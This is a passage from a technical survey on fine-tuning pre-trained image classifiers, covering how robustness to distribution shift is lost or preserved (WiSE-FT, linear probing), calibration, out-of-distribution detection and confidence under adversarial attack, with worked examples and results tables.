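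Stopping fine-tuning at the peak does not solve the problem, because accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 was still rising when effective robustness began to fall. A model saved at the peak is unusually robust for its accuracy but less accurate on both sets than the finished one. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test images were misclassified by every ordinary network in the comparison, but the best pre-trained model at its peak classified a tenth of them correctly.

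The group tried to preserve the robustness advantage by mixing pre-training images into the fine-tuning data. Without them, the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell from 69% to 39%. With them, it fell only to 63%, but the network's effective robustness on re-collected CIFAR-10 images did not improve. A network can therefore stay accurate on its old task and still lose its robustness on the new one. Reusing the old classes and changing the order of easy and hard examples did not help either.

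Fine-tuning does not always eliminate effective robustness. One of the large ResNets lost all of it on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found no decline on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, over 12 epochs of fine-tuning.

### Feature distortion

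Part of the damage can come from the new final layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain this using a two-layer linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. In the single-layer model of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning preserves whatever pre-training learned in directions that the new data does not cover. Adding a second layer changes this because all directions share the final layer, so fitting it to the new data can also change predictions in the directions that data does not cover.

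The smallest version has a backbone $b = (b_1, b_2)$, a final layer consisting of one number $v$, and the output

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

Suppose the right answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pre-training has produced $b = (1, 1)$. These features are perfect, and the model only needs $v = 2$. The fine-tuning data, however, contains only the input $(1, 0)$, with the answer 2. If $e = v b_1 - 2$ is the error on it, the gradients of the squared error are

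$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2 e\, b_1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_1} = 2 e\, v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_2} = 0$$

Linear probing keeps $b$ fixed and raises $v$ to 2. The model then also gives the right answer for the unseen input $(0, 1)$.

When full fine-tuning starts from an arbitrary $v = 1$, the error is −1 and both nonzero gradients are −2, so a step of size 0.1 raises $v$ and $b_1$ to 1.2 each. Both keep rising until they reach $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The training error is now zero, but $b_2$ is still 1, so the output for $(0, 1)$ is 1.41 instead of 2. Fine-tuning has made part of the correction in the backbone instead of the final layer, and only in the direction that the training data covers. Kumar's group calls this feature distortion.

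With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant throughout, which gives the end point for any start:

| Starting $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.91 | 0.69 | 2 | 2.91 |

Fine-tuning leaves the features intact only if the final layer already fits them. Stopping early does not help, because $v$ never passes through 2 from any of the other starting points. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks with many features. If the pre-trained features are good and the new data includes directions missing from the fine-tuning data, the error of full fine-tuning under shift stays above a positive bound throughout training.

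Unlike full fine-tuning, linear probing cannot correct the pre-trained features, so if they are slightly wrong for the new task, no final layer can fit the training data exactly.

### Linear probing, then full fine-tuning

The table suggests training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there, as robust linear initialisation does for adversarial fine-tuning. The first stage takes little computation when training doesn't involve attacks.

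Kumar's group tested this on ten shifts, including the ImageNet sets, satellite images from other continents and animal species missing from the training set:

| Method | Average accuracy, same distribution | Average accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning varies a lot by dataset. For networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy and linear probing 79.7%. Without that case, linear probing's average lead shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0. Full fine-tuning did better on the two datasets that closely resemble the training distribution. On one of them, a re-collected set of CIFAR-10 images, it scored 92.3% to linear probing's 82.7%. The combined method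 did best or nearly best on all ten datasets.

Two checks support the theory. Even when the group used the shifted test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and linear probing 67.1%. When they switched to a backbone with worse features, full fine-tuning was more accurate under shift, at 71% versus 66%, which is possible under the theory.

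A third check is less convincing. The group measured how far a deep network's features moved during full fine-tuning and found an average distance of 0.0188 for images like the training images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. Features moved less for shifted images, as predicted, but the difference was small, whereas in the linear model features do not move at all in directions absent from the training data. Starting from a trained final layer cut both distances to about 6% of those values, so the remedy clearly protects the features, whether or not uneven movement causes the harm.

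Linear probing does not always do well under shift. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods across six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest average accuracy outside the training domain (61%), and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). The other methods differed little. Weak features or mild shifts would produce this pattern under Kumar's theory, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm either explanation.

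### Averaging the weights

Wortsman's group found a remedy that needs no change to the fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the zero-shot model as usual and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the zero-shot weights, $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned weights and $\alpha$ for the mixing coefficient, between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it runs as fast as the original. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when there is no better information.

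With that value, the fully fine-tuned CLIP model from the first table reaches 86.8% on ImageNet, 0.6 points more than before averaging. Its average on the five shifted sets rises from 68.6% to 76.9%, 3.5 points above the zero-shot model. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for the shifted sets adds only half a point. On ImageNetV2 the averaged model scores 79.5%, and the curve predicts 77.7%, so its effective robustness is about 1.8 points. This is less than a third of the zero-shot model's 5.8 points, but the averaged model's ImageNet accuracy is ten points higher.

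The gains extend to other data. Averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$ added 3.5 points over the fine-tuned model on satellite images from a new period and new regions, 6.2 on images from wildlife cameras in new places, about 2 on each of two re-collected versions of CIFAR-10, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. Accuracy on the original distribution never fell by more than 0.3 points.

Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart. Someone with only ImageNet-like test images would not have noticed the larger gap. Trying several values of $\alpha$ requires no further training.

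### When averaging works

If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' logits. This helps when each model is more confident on the images it handles better. Wortsman's group found this pattern, with the zero-shot model more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one more confident on ImageNet. For example, suppose that for a sketch, the correct class's logit is 4 higher than a wrong class's in the zero-shot model but 1 lower in the fine-tuned model. In the averaged model, the correct class's logit is 1.5 higher.

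For a whole network this argument no longer applies, because the output is not linear in the weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights usually gives a network that does no better than guessing. WiSE-FT avoids this because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one. On ImageNet and the five shifted sets, accuracy along the straight line between them was always at least as high as the matching average of the two accuracies:

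$$\text{acc}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1\big) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\text{acc}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\text{acc}(\theta_1)$$

This is an observation, not a theorem, and nobody has fully explained it. It could fail if fine-tuning moved the weights too far.

The pre-trained model must also be able to attempt the task before fine-tuning, as CLIP can with class names, but it need not do the task well. Averaging still helped on the satellite and wildlife images, where zero-shot accuracy was below 30%. For backbones without a zero-shot classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages the linear-probed model with the one fine-tuned from it. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) uses the averaged model as a teacher, whose outputs another network learns to imitate. This improved ordinary fine-tuning, but less than the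 paper's own training method did.

### More pre-training data, larger losses

One might expect the model with the most robustness at the start to have the most left at the end. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, found otherwise. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, takes eight shifted versions of ImageNet, fine-tunes a model on one of them and tests it on the other seven. If $A_i^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ after fine-tuning on set $i$, the score for set $i$ is the average change:

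$$RI_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \ne i}\Big(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\Big)$$

The final score averages this over all eight choices of $i$. The next table gives the score in percentage points for one transformer, ViT-B/16, after three kinds of pre-training. ImageNet-21k has 14 million labelled images, and LAION-2B has two billion captioned ones. Every model was also trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet before the test.

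| Method | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Average accuracy before fine-tuning* | *42.7%* | *57.8%* | *61.5%* |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Average of four models | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

After full fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averages about 23%, little more than half the average of the model trained only on ImageNet. These models differ in training method as well as data, but CLIP models of one design show the same trend. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.3, 23.8 and 33.0 points for models pre-trained on 100 million, 400 million and two billion LAION images, respectively, and the model pre-trained on the fewest images ended with the highest accuracy.

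A random final layer cannot be the cause here, because the models in the table already had a final layer trained on ImageNet's classes. This would explain why linear probing before fine-tuning makes almost no difference to the LAION-2B model. Hwang's group also ruled out an unusual image style, since fine-tuning on ImageNet's own validation photographs did similar damage. The layer whose outputs changed most did not explain the damage either, and freezing it made the damage worse. The size of the fine-tuning set did matter, as CLIP lost far more accuracy when it trained on a few images per class than on a large share of ImageNet.

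The optimiser matters even more. All the figures above come from plain stochastic gradient descent with a single learning rate. With AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points instead of 38.1. Hwang and colleagues note that LAION-2B and OpenAI's CLIP data were still the least robust choices for this transformer. But the LAION-2B model would still be at about 56.7% after losing 4.8 points. The model trained only on ImageNet would have to gain 14 points to catch up, and no method in the benchmark improved it by more than 3.9. The ImageNet-21k model could still end up slightly ahead. So a larger pre-training set can lead to a larger loss, but it leaves a much worse model only when the fine-tuning is harsh.

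### More elaborate methods against the simple ones

The last row of the table shows WiSE-FT combined with two methods for reducing forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task, and learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the model to keep giving its old outputs on the new images. Hwang's group averaged the weights of the original model and three fine-tuned versions, one trained ordinarily, one with EWC and one with LwF.

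The average of four models beats WiSE-FT by 0.3 points after pre-training on ImageNet and by 0.5 after ImageNet-21k, a small gain for training three models instead of one. After LAION-2B the gain is 3.7 points, but EWC alone does better, with a loss of 12.5. Linear probing loses least, although it tends to learn the new task less well. FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the contrastive objective used in its pre-training, reduced the loss only from 37.4 points to 36.6 on a CLIP model trained on two billion images, while WiSE-FT reduced it to 23.2.

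### Which properties of the pre-training data matter

Ramanujan's group changed one property of the pre-training data at a time, then fine-tuned each network on iWildCam's 130,000 photographs of 182 animal species. They tested the networks on photographs from cameras that were not in the training set. They chose this task because ImageNet pre-training clearly raises effective robustness on it.

| Change to the pre-training data | Effect on robustness after fine-tuning |
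|---|---|
| Fewer images | Lower, but 25,000 images still helped clearly. With 5,000 the benefit was gone. |
| Coarser labels | Slightly lower with 232 classes instead of 1,000. Even five classes beat training from scratch. |
| Only objects, or only animals | No difference between the two, although the task is to recognise animals. |
| More classes with fewer images each | None, if the total stayed the same. |
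| Less variety within each class | None, down to a third of the subclasses. |
| Wildlife photographs instead of ImageNet | None, at equal size. |
| Computer-generated fractals | Much lower, but still better than no pre-training. |
| Images from a diffusion model | None at 150,000 images, slightly lower at a million. |

The number of images had the largest effect. Andreassen's group also found that larger random subsets of JFT gave higher peaks of effective robustness, up to a plateau. They credit diversity as well, but the datasets they compared for this also differed in size, so Ramanujan's experiments are the better test of diversity alone.

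On iWildCam too, more pre-training images helped only up to a point. Fine-tuned CLIP models, including OpenAI's, fell on the same line as networks pre-trained on the far smaller ImageNet, so they gained no extra effective robustness. They did not collapse as in ImageNet-RIB, perhaps because iWildCam is a much larger fine-tuning set than most in that benchmark.

These results may not carry over to other shifts. On satellite images, for example, ImageNet pre-training does not improve effective robustness. Ramanujan and colleagues also found mixed results within a collection of drawings, paintings and photographs, where pre-training raised effective robustness for some pairs of styles but not others. They leave open what distinguishes the shifts where it helps.

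## Does pre-training make a classifier's confidence more reliable?

A classifier that makes mistakes can still be useful if its confidence indicates which answers to check. Hendrycks and his co-authors reported in 2019 that pre-training brings confidence closer to accuracy and makes images from unknown classes easier to detect. These experiments used only standard pre-training and were separate from the study's work on adversarial examples.

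### Calibration error and temperature scaling

A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. To test this, researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_i$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

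Here is an invented example with 1,000 images and three bins:

| Bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 200 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Medium confidence | 300 | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| High confidence | 500 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 points. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Here it is 6.9 points.

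A classifier can have a low calibration error without being useful. For example, on ten equally common classes, a program that always answers "cat" with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 10% of the time.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct confidence after training. It divides all the logits by one number $T$, chosen on held-out labelled images to make the correct labels as likely as possible. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a confidence of 67%. With $T = 2$ this falls to 51%, and with $T = 0.5$ it rises to 87%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

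Calibration error is also hard to measure precisely. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that wide bins can hide errors, while bins with few images add errors that aren't real. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected accuracy of 80% in a bin of 100 images, its measured accuracy will typically be about 4 points too high or too low by chance alone.

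### Calibration in the 2019 study

Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained a Wide ResNet 40-2 on downsampled ImageNet images and fine-tuned it on three datasets. One of these, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 of ImageNet's classes, so they removed those classes from the pre-training set for that test. The table gives errors in percentage points. The mean absolute error has the same form as the ECE.

| Dataset | Mean absolute error, from scratch | Mean absolute error, pre-trained | RMS error, from scratch | RMS error, pre-trained |
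|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

The improvement is too large to be due to chance. With bins of 100 images, chance could account for much of the pre-trained network's RMS error of 3.6 on CIFAR-100, but very little of the 13.3 for the network without pre-training. Pre-training on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, worked almost as well as pre-training on ImageNet, with an RMS error of 3.1 on CIFAR-10.

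The cause is less certain, because the networks also differed in how long they trained on the target task. The pre-trained networks trained for 10 epochs on CIFAR or 20 on Tiny ImageNet, at a low learning rate and without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The others trained for 100 epochs with dropout. Long training can cause overconfidence by itself. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower the cross-entropy loss by enlarging its logits. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is correct. Confidence then keeps rising on test images too, even though the network misclassifies some of them.

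Temperature scaling could have helped separate the two causes, since it corrects general overconfidence whatever its source. It lowered the pre-trained network's RMS calibration error on Tiny ImageNet from 4.15 to 3.55. But Hendrycks's group does not report the error for a network trained from scratch and then rescaled, so temperature scaling, which fits a single number, might have achieved most of the same improvement without pre-training.

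### More pre-training data

Minderer's group tested whether more pre-training data improves calibration, using a family of ResNets called BiT. The networks differed in their pre-training set, and all of them were fine-tuned and tested on ImageNet. The table gives the ECE after temperature scaling, in percentage points:

| Pre-training set | Images | Smaller network (R50x1) | Larger network (R101x3) |
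|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85 | 2.72 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| JFT | 300 million | 1.85 | 2.36 |

The larger datasets raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. The first row involves no outside images, because ImageNet is also the target task. These networks also differed in how long they were pre-trained, so the group varied the number of images and the training time separately. The number of images made no significant difference, while longer pre-training made the networks more accurate and slightly worse calibrated.

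This could be consistent with the 2019 result. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR, so a network is less likely to become overconfident by memorising them. Pre-training may help calibration mainly when the target dataset is small, much as He's group found for accuracy.

Architecture mattered more in Minderer's comparison. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, were better calibrated than BiT networks of similar accuracy, even after temperature scaling. Networks pre-trained without labels, or with social media hashtags as labels, were worse calibrated for their accuracy than ResNets trained on proper labels. The evidence that architecture caused the differences is partly by elimination, because the model families were also trained differently.

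For many uses, these differences in calibration matter less than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks in a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than 70% of images.

### Underconfident networks

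Some newer pre-trained networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, all pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, were right more often on ImageNet than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6 and 2.1 points, respectively.

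The older transformer had also been pre-trained on a version of the full ImageNet collection, so the pre-training images alone can't explain its lower error. Differences in regularisation might explain it. For example, training with softened labels pushes a network towards about 90% confidence even on images it always gets right. Hekler's group did not separate the effects of architecture, pre-training and regularisation.

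The pattern also did not hold for medical images. The researchers fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which are convolutional, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four. A hospital therefore can't assume that backbones will rank the same for calibration on its own images as they do on ImageNet.

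### Calibration under distribution shift

Shifted images usually lower accuracy more than confidence. This worsens the calibration of an overconfident network but can improve that of an underconfident one. Suppose a network has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on ordinary images, and 70% accuracy and 68% confidence on shifted ones. The gap between accuracy and confidence shrinks from 9 points to 2, although the network makes more than twice as many mistakes.

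Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of the three newer networks was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower on ImageNetV2, the re-collected test set, than on ImageNet, while that of the older ones was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. On ImageNet-C, the newer networks' calibration error fell as the corruptions became more severe.

Temperature scaling can undo this accidental benefit. When it is fitted on ordinary ImageNet pictures, it raises an underconfident network's confidence, which may then be too high on shifted pictures. At the two highest severities of ImageNet-C, it increased EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. Recalibration still helped the older ResNet and vision transformer on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, so the risk depends on whether the original network was overconfident or underconfident.

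More generally, Minderer's group found that across several shifted test sets, more accurate networks tended to be better calibrated, and larger networks kept their calibration better than smaller ones. Pre-training that raises accuracy under shift might therefore also improve calibration, but a correlation across trained networks doesn't establish that.

### CLIP before and after prompt tuning

The evidence on zero-shot CLIP is mixed. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet, but *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that CLIP is generally miscalibrated across a range of prompts and datasets. The results may differ partly because the later work includes a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M rather than OpenAI's data. The paper also proposes a one-parameter correction that preserves zero-shot use,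 although temperature scaling with labelled examples still works better.

Adapting CLIP can make its confidence reliable on some classes and unreliable on others. One way to adapt it is prompt tuning, which replaces the wording around the class name with vectors learned from a few labelled images (*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, 2024). *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested two versions of prompt tuning on Stanford Cars, tuning on some car models and testing on both those models and others. Before tuning, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 was almost perfectly calibrated on both groups.

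One version of prompt tuning, CoOp, stayed well calibrated on the classes it was tuned on but became overconfident on new ones. The other, KgCoOp, limits how far tuning can move the prompt. It stayed calibrated on the new classes but became underconfident on the tuned ones. Checking calibration only on the tuned classes would therefore have favoured CoOp and missed its overconfidence on new classes.

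### Recognising images from unknown classes

A classifier trained on animals still has to choose an animal when shown a car. The simplest way to detect such out-of-distribution images is to reject any image for which the classifier's highest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, falls below a threshold.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image from an unknown class gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen one from a known class. Suppose three known images get confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unknown ones get 0.70 and 0.40. The known image has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of a known and an unknown image, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would ruin calibration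 but leave the AUROC unchanged.

Hendrycks and colleagues used this method with eight kinds of unknown image for each dataset. Each cell gives the AUROC in percent from scratch, then with pre-training:

| Unknown images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2 / 96.7 | 48.8 / 96.5 | 49.4 / 67.4 |
| Rademacher noise (each value one of two extremes) | 97.5 / 97.6 | 52.3 / 98.8 | 70.7 / 75.0 |
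| Artificial blobs | 94.7 / 97.2 | 85.9 / 89.6 | 76.2 / 69.5 |
| Textures | 88.3 / 93.7 | 73.5 / 79.7 | 68.7 / 72.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.8 / 95.7 | 74.5 / 79.6 | 86.6 / 89.1 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.4 / 91.0 | 74.1 / 74.6 | 76.8 / 74.6 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.7 / 93.7 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 73.2 / 71.6 |
| Other object classes | 87.1 / 90.7 | 75.5 / 75.3 | 72.7 / 71.7 |
| **Mean of all eight** | **91.5 / 94.5** | **69.4 / 83.1** | **71.8 / 73.9** |
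| **Mean of the five real sets** | **88.7 / 93.0** | **73.6 / 76.0** | **75.6 / 75.9** |

About 86% of the 13.7-point gain on CIFAR-100, the study's most impressive detection result, comes from the two kinds of random noise. The network trained from scratch was about as confident on noise as on photographs, and pre-training corrected that. On the five sets of real images, the mean detection score rose by only 2.4 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the mean hardly changed, and detection got worse on four of the eight sets. CIFAR-10 is the only one of the three datasets where pre-training clearly helped with every set of real images.

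Recognising noise is somewhat useful because a broken camera can produce it, but the hardest realistic task is recognising that an object is unknown when it resembles known ones. In a 2019 experiment, pre-training made no difference to how well a CIFAR-100 classifier recognised CIFAR-10 pictures as unknown.

### Larger backbones and similar classes

Two years later, larger pre-trained networks did much better on that task. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised the AUROC from a previous best of about 85% to 96%. They fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and compared the highest softmax probability with a score based on the network's features:

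$$d(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the features vary within classes. This Mahalanobis distance is large when an image is far from every known class, even if the classifier's confidence is high.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, highest softmax probability | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
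|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet, R50x1 | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT ResNet, R101x3 | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

Higher accuracy can't explain the transformer's lead, because the larger ResNet is slightly more accurate. Pre-training with labels also helped. The last two networks have almost the same accuracy, but the one pre-trained with labels scores 4 to 8 points higher.

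The scores may be high partly because pre-training included images of the "unknown" classes. ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs, cars and other CIFAR-10 objects, so pre-training with labels had already trained the network to distinguish them from other things. This is useful if a product will be used on the same objects, but it makes the result weaker evidence about truly unfamiliar ones. Removing the related classes from pre-training, as the 2019 study did in its robustness experiments, would test how much they matter.

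Fort and colleagues also gave the models information about the unknown classes. One labelled example of each class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. CLIP reached 94.8% when given only the names of the unknown classes as extra captions to choose from. These methods suit systems whose operators know roughly which unknown classes will appear. For comparison, the researchers tried the task themselves and scored about 96%.

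### Test sets that contain known objects

Flawed test sets may explain some of the disappointing results on real images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 pictures from each of the sets commonly used to test ImageNet classifiers. Excluding unclear cases, they found an object from ImageNet's classes in 59.5% of the Places pictures, 57.0% of Species and 25.6% of Textures. A picture labelled "striped", for example, might show a zebra, which is one of ImageNet's classes.

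These mistakes lower the scores of good networks most. A strong network recognises the zebra with high confidence, which counts as a failure to reject an unknown image, while a weaker network that misses the zebra scores better because its confidence is low. On Places, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.405 × 100% + 0.595 × 50% = 70% if it treated the contaminated pictures like any other known ones.

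The 2019 study also used Places365 and Textures, but its classifiers had far fewer classes. Tiny ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the scene pictures used to test its classifier may also contain objects from those classes. Pre-training may therefore have helped more on Tiny ImageNet than the scores indicate.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures from 64 classes, and checked that each picture contained no ImageNet objects. On this set, larger pre-training sets generally improved out-of-distribution detection, especially with methods that use the network's features. The type of pre-training also had a strong effect, so the number of images alone does not predict how well a backbone will do. Few detection methods consistently beat using the highest softmax probability. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes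 a larger hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 pictures from 637 classes.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a broader benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods, uses NINCO as one of its harder tests. For CIFAR, it removes more than a thousand overlapping pictures from each of two test sets. It also reserves separate unknown classes for tuning, so that researchers can't tune a method to the final test. But its other hard test for ImageNet is SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf's group had found known objects in 41.6% of the pictures they checked. The benchmark uses 980 of SSB-hard's 1,000 classes, so much of the problem probably remains.

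No method was best on every dataset. All of them had difficulty when the test also included shifted pictures of known classes, such as a blurred dog or a drawing of one. The detector should accept these pictures and reject unknown objects, but both kinds of image tend to lower a classifier's confidence. Pre-training on varied images could help by raising the classifier's confidence on the drawing, provided it doesn't also do so on the unknown object.

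### Confidence under attack

After standard pre-training and fine-tuning, a classifier's accuracy under a strong attack is close to zero, so there are almost no correct answers to identify by their confidence. An adversarially trained classifier still gets some answers right. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested whether such a classifier is less confident in its wrong answers. None of the training methods they compared on CIFAR includes pre-training on other images, so their results apply to adversarial training without it.

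They measured this mainly with the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gets a randomly chosen image wrong and is nevertheless more confident about it than about another random image. If $a$ is the accuracy, this probability is

$$\text{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

where the AUROC now compares right answers with wrong ones. The first term covers pairs in which both answers are wrong, and the second covers pairs with one right and one wrong. A lower AUGRC can therefore come from higher accuracy or from better ordering. The formula makes it possible to separate them, as in the last column of this table for a Wide ResNet 34-10 on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255:

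| Training method | Robust accuracy | AUGRC | AUROC implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.63% | 12.32% | 97.5% |
| Plain, with weight perturbation | 53.57% | 11.64% | 96.5% |
| TRADES | 52.92% | 12.82% | 93.0% |
| TRADES, with weight perturbation | 55.85% | 11.26% | 93.9% |
| IKL-AT, a newer relative of TRADES | 56.18% | 11.27% | 93.2% |
| EV-AT, their own method | 55.38% | 10.70% | 97.0% |

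Plain adversarial training has the lowest robust accuracy in the table, but its confidence scores are the best at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones. The TRADES family is more accurate but more often assigns high confidence to incorrect predictions. This supports the group's main finding that higher robust accuracy does not reliably bring better uncertainty estimates. Their statement that uncertainty "no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions" under attack is too strong, since the correct prediction has the higher confidence in more than 90% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction.

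A few confident mistakes can still make a system hard to use. The researchers measured what share of attacked images classifiers trained with another form of data augmentation could accept if at most 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. TRADES with weight perturbation could accept 26% and IKL-AT 23%. The TRADES network was right on 52.4% of the images, so it could have accepted about 55% if its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

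EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, changes what the network outputs. For each class $c$ it gives an amount of evidence $e_c \ge 0$, and the confidence is

$$p_c = \frac{e_c + 1}{\sum_k (e_k + 1)}$$

With ten classes and no evidence, each class gets a probability of 10%. If the only evidence is 9 for "cat", the probability of "cat" rises to 53%, and if that evidence is 90, it rises to 91%. During training, PGD searches for the allowed change to the image that most distorts the logarithms of $e_c + 1$, where $e_c$ is the evidence for class $c$, and the loss penalises that distortion. A second part of the loss rewards correct answers on unaltered images and discourages evidence for wrong classes.

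EV-AT averaged 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.5% across four kinds of augmentation and both clean and attacked images, while TRADES with weight perturbation averaged 70.3% and 7.7%. EV-AT also uses weight perturbation, and its lead depends on it. In the one setting where the researchers removed it, EV-AT's average accuracy fell from 71.5% to 68.5%, matching TRADES with weight perturbation.

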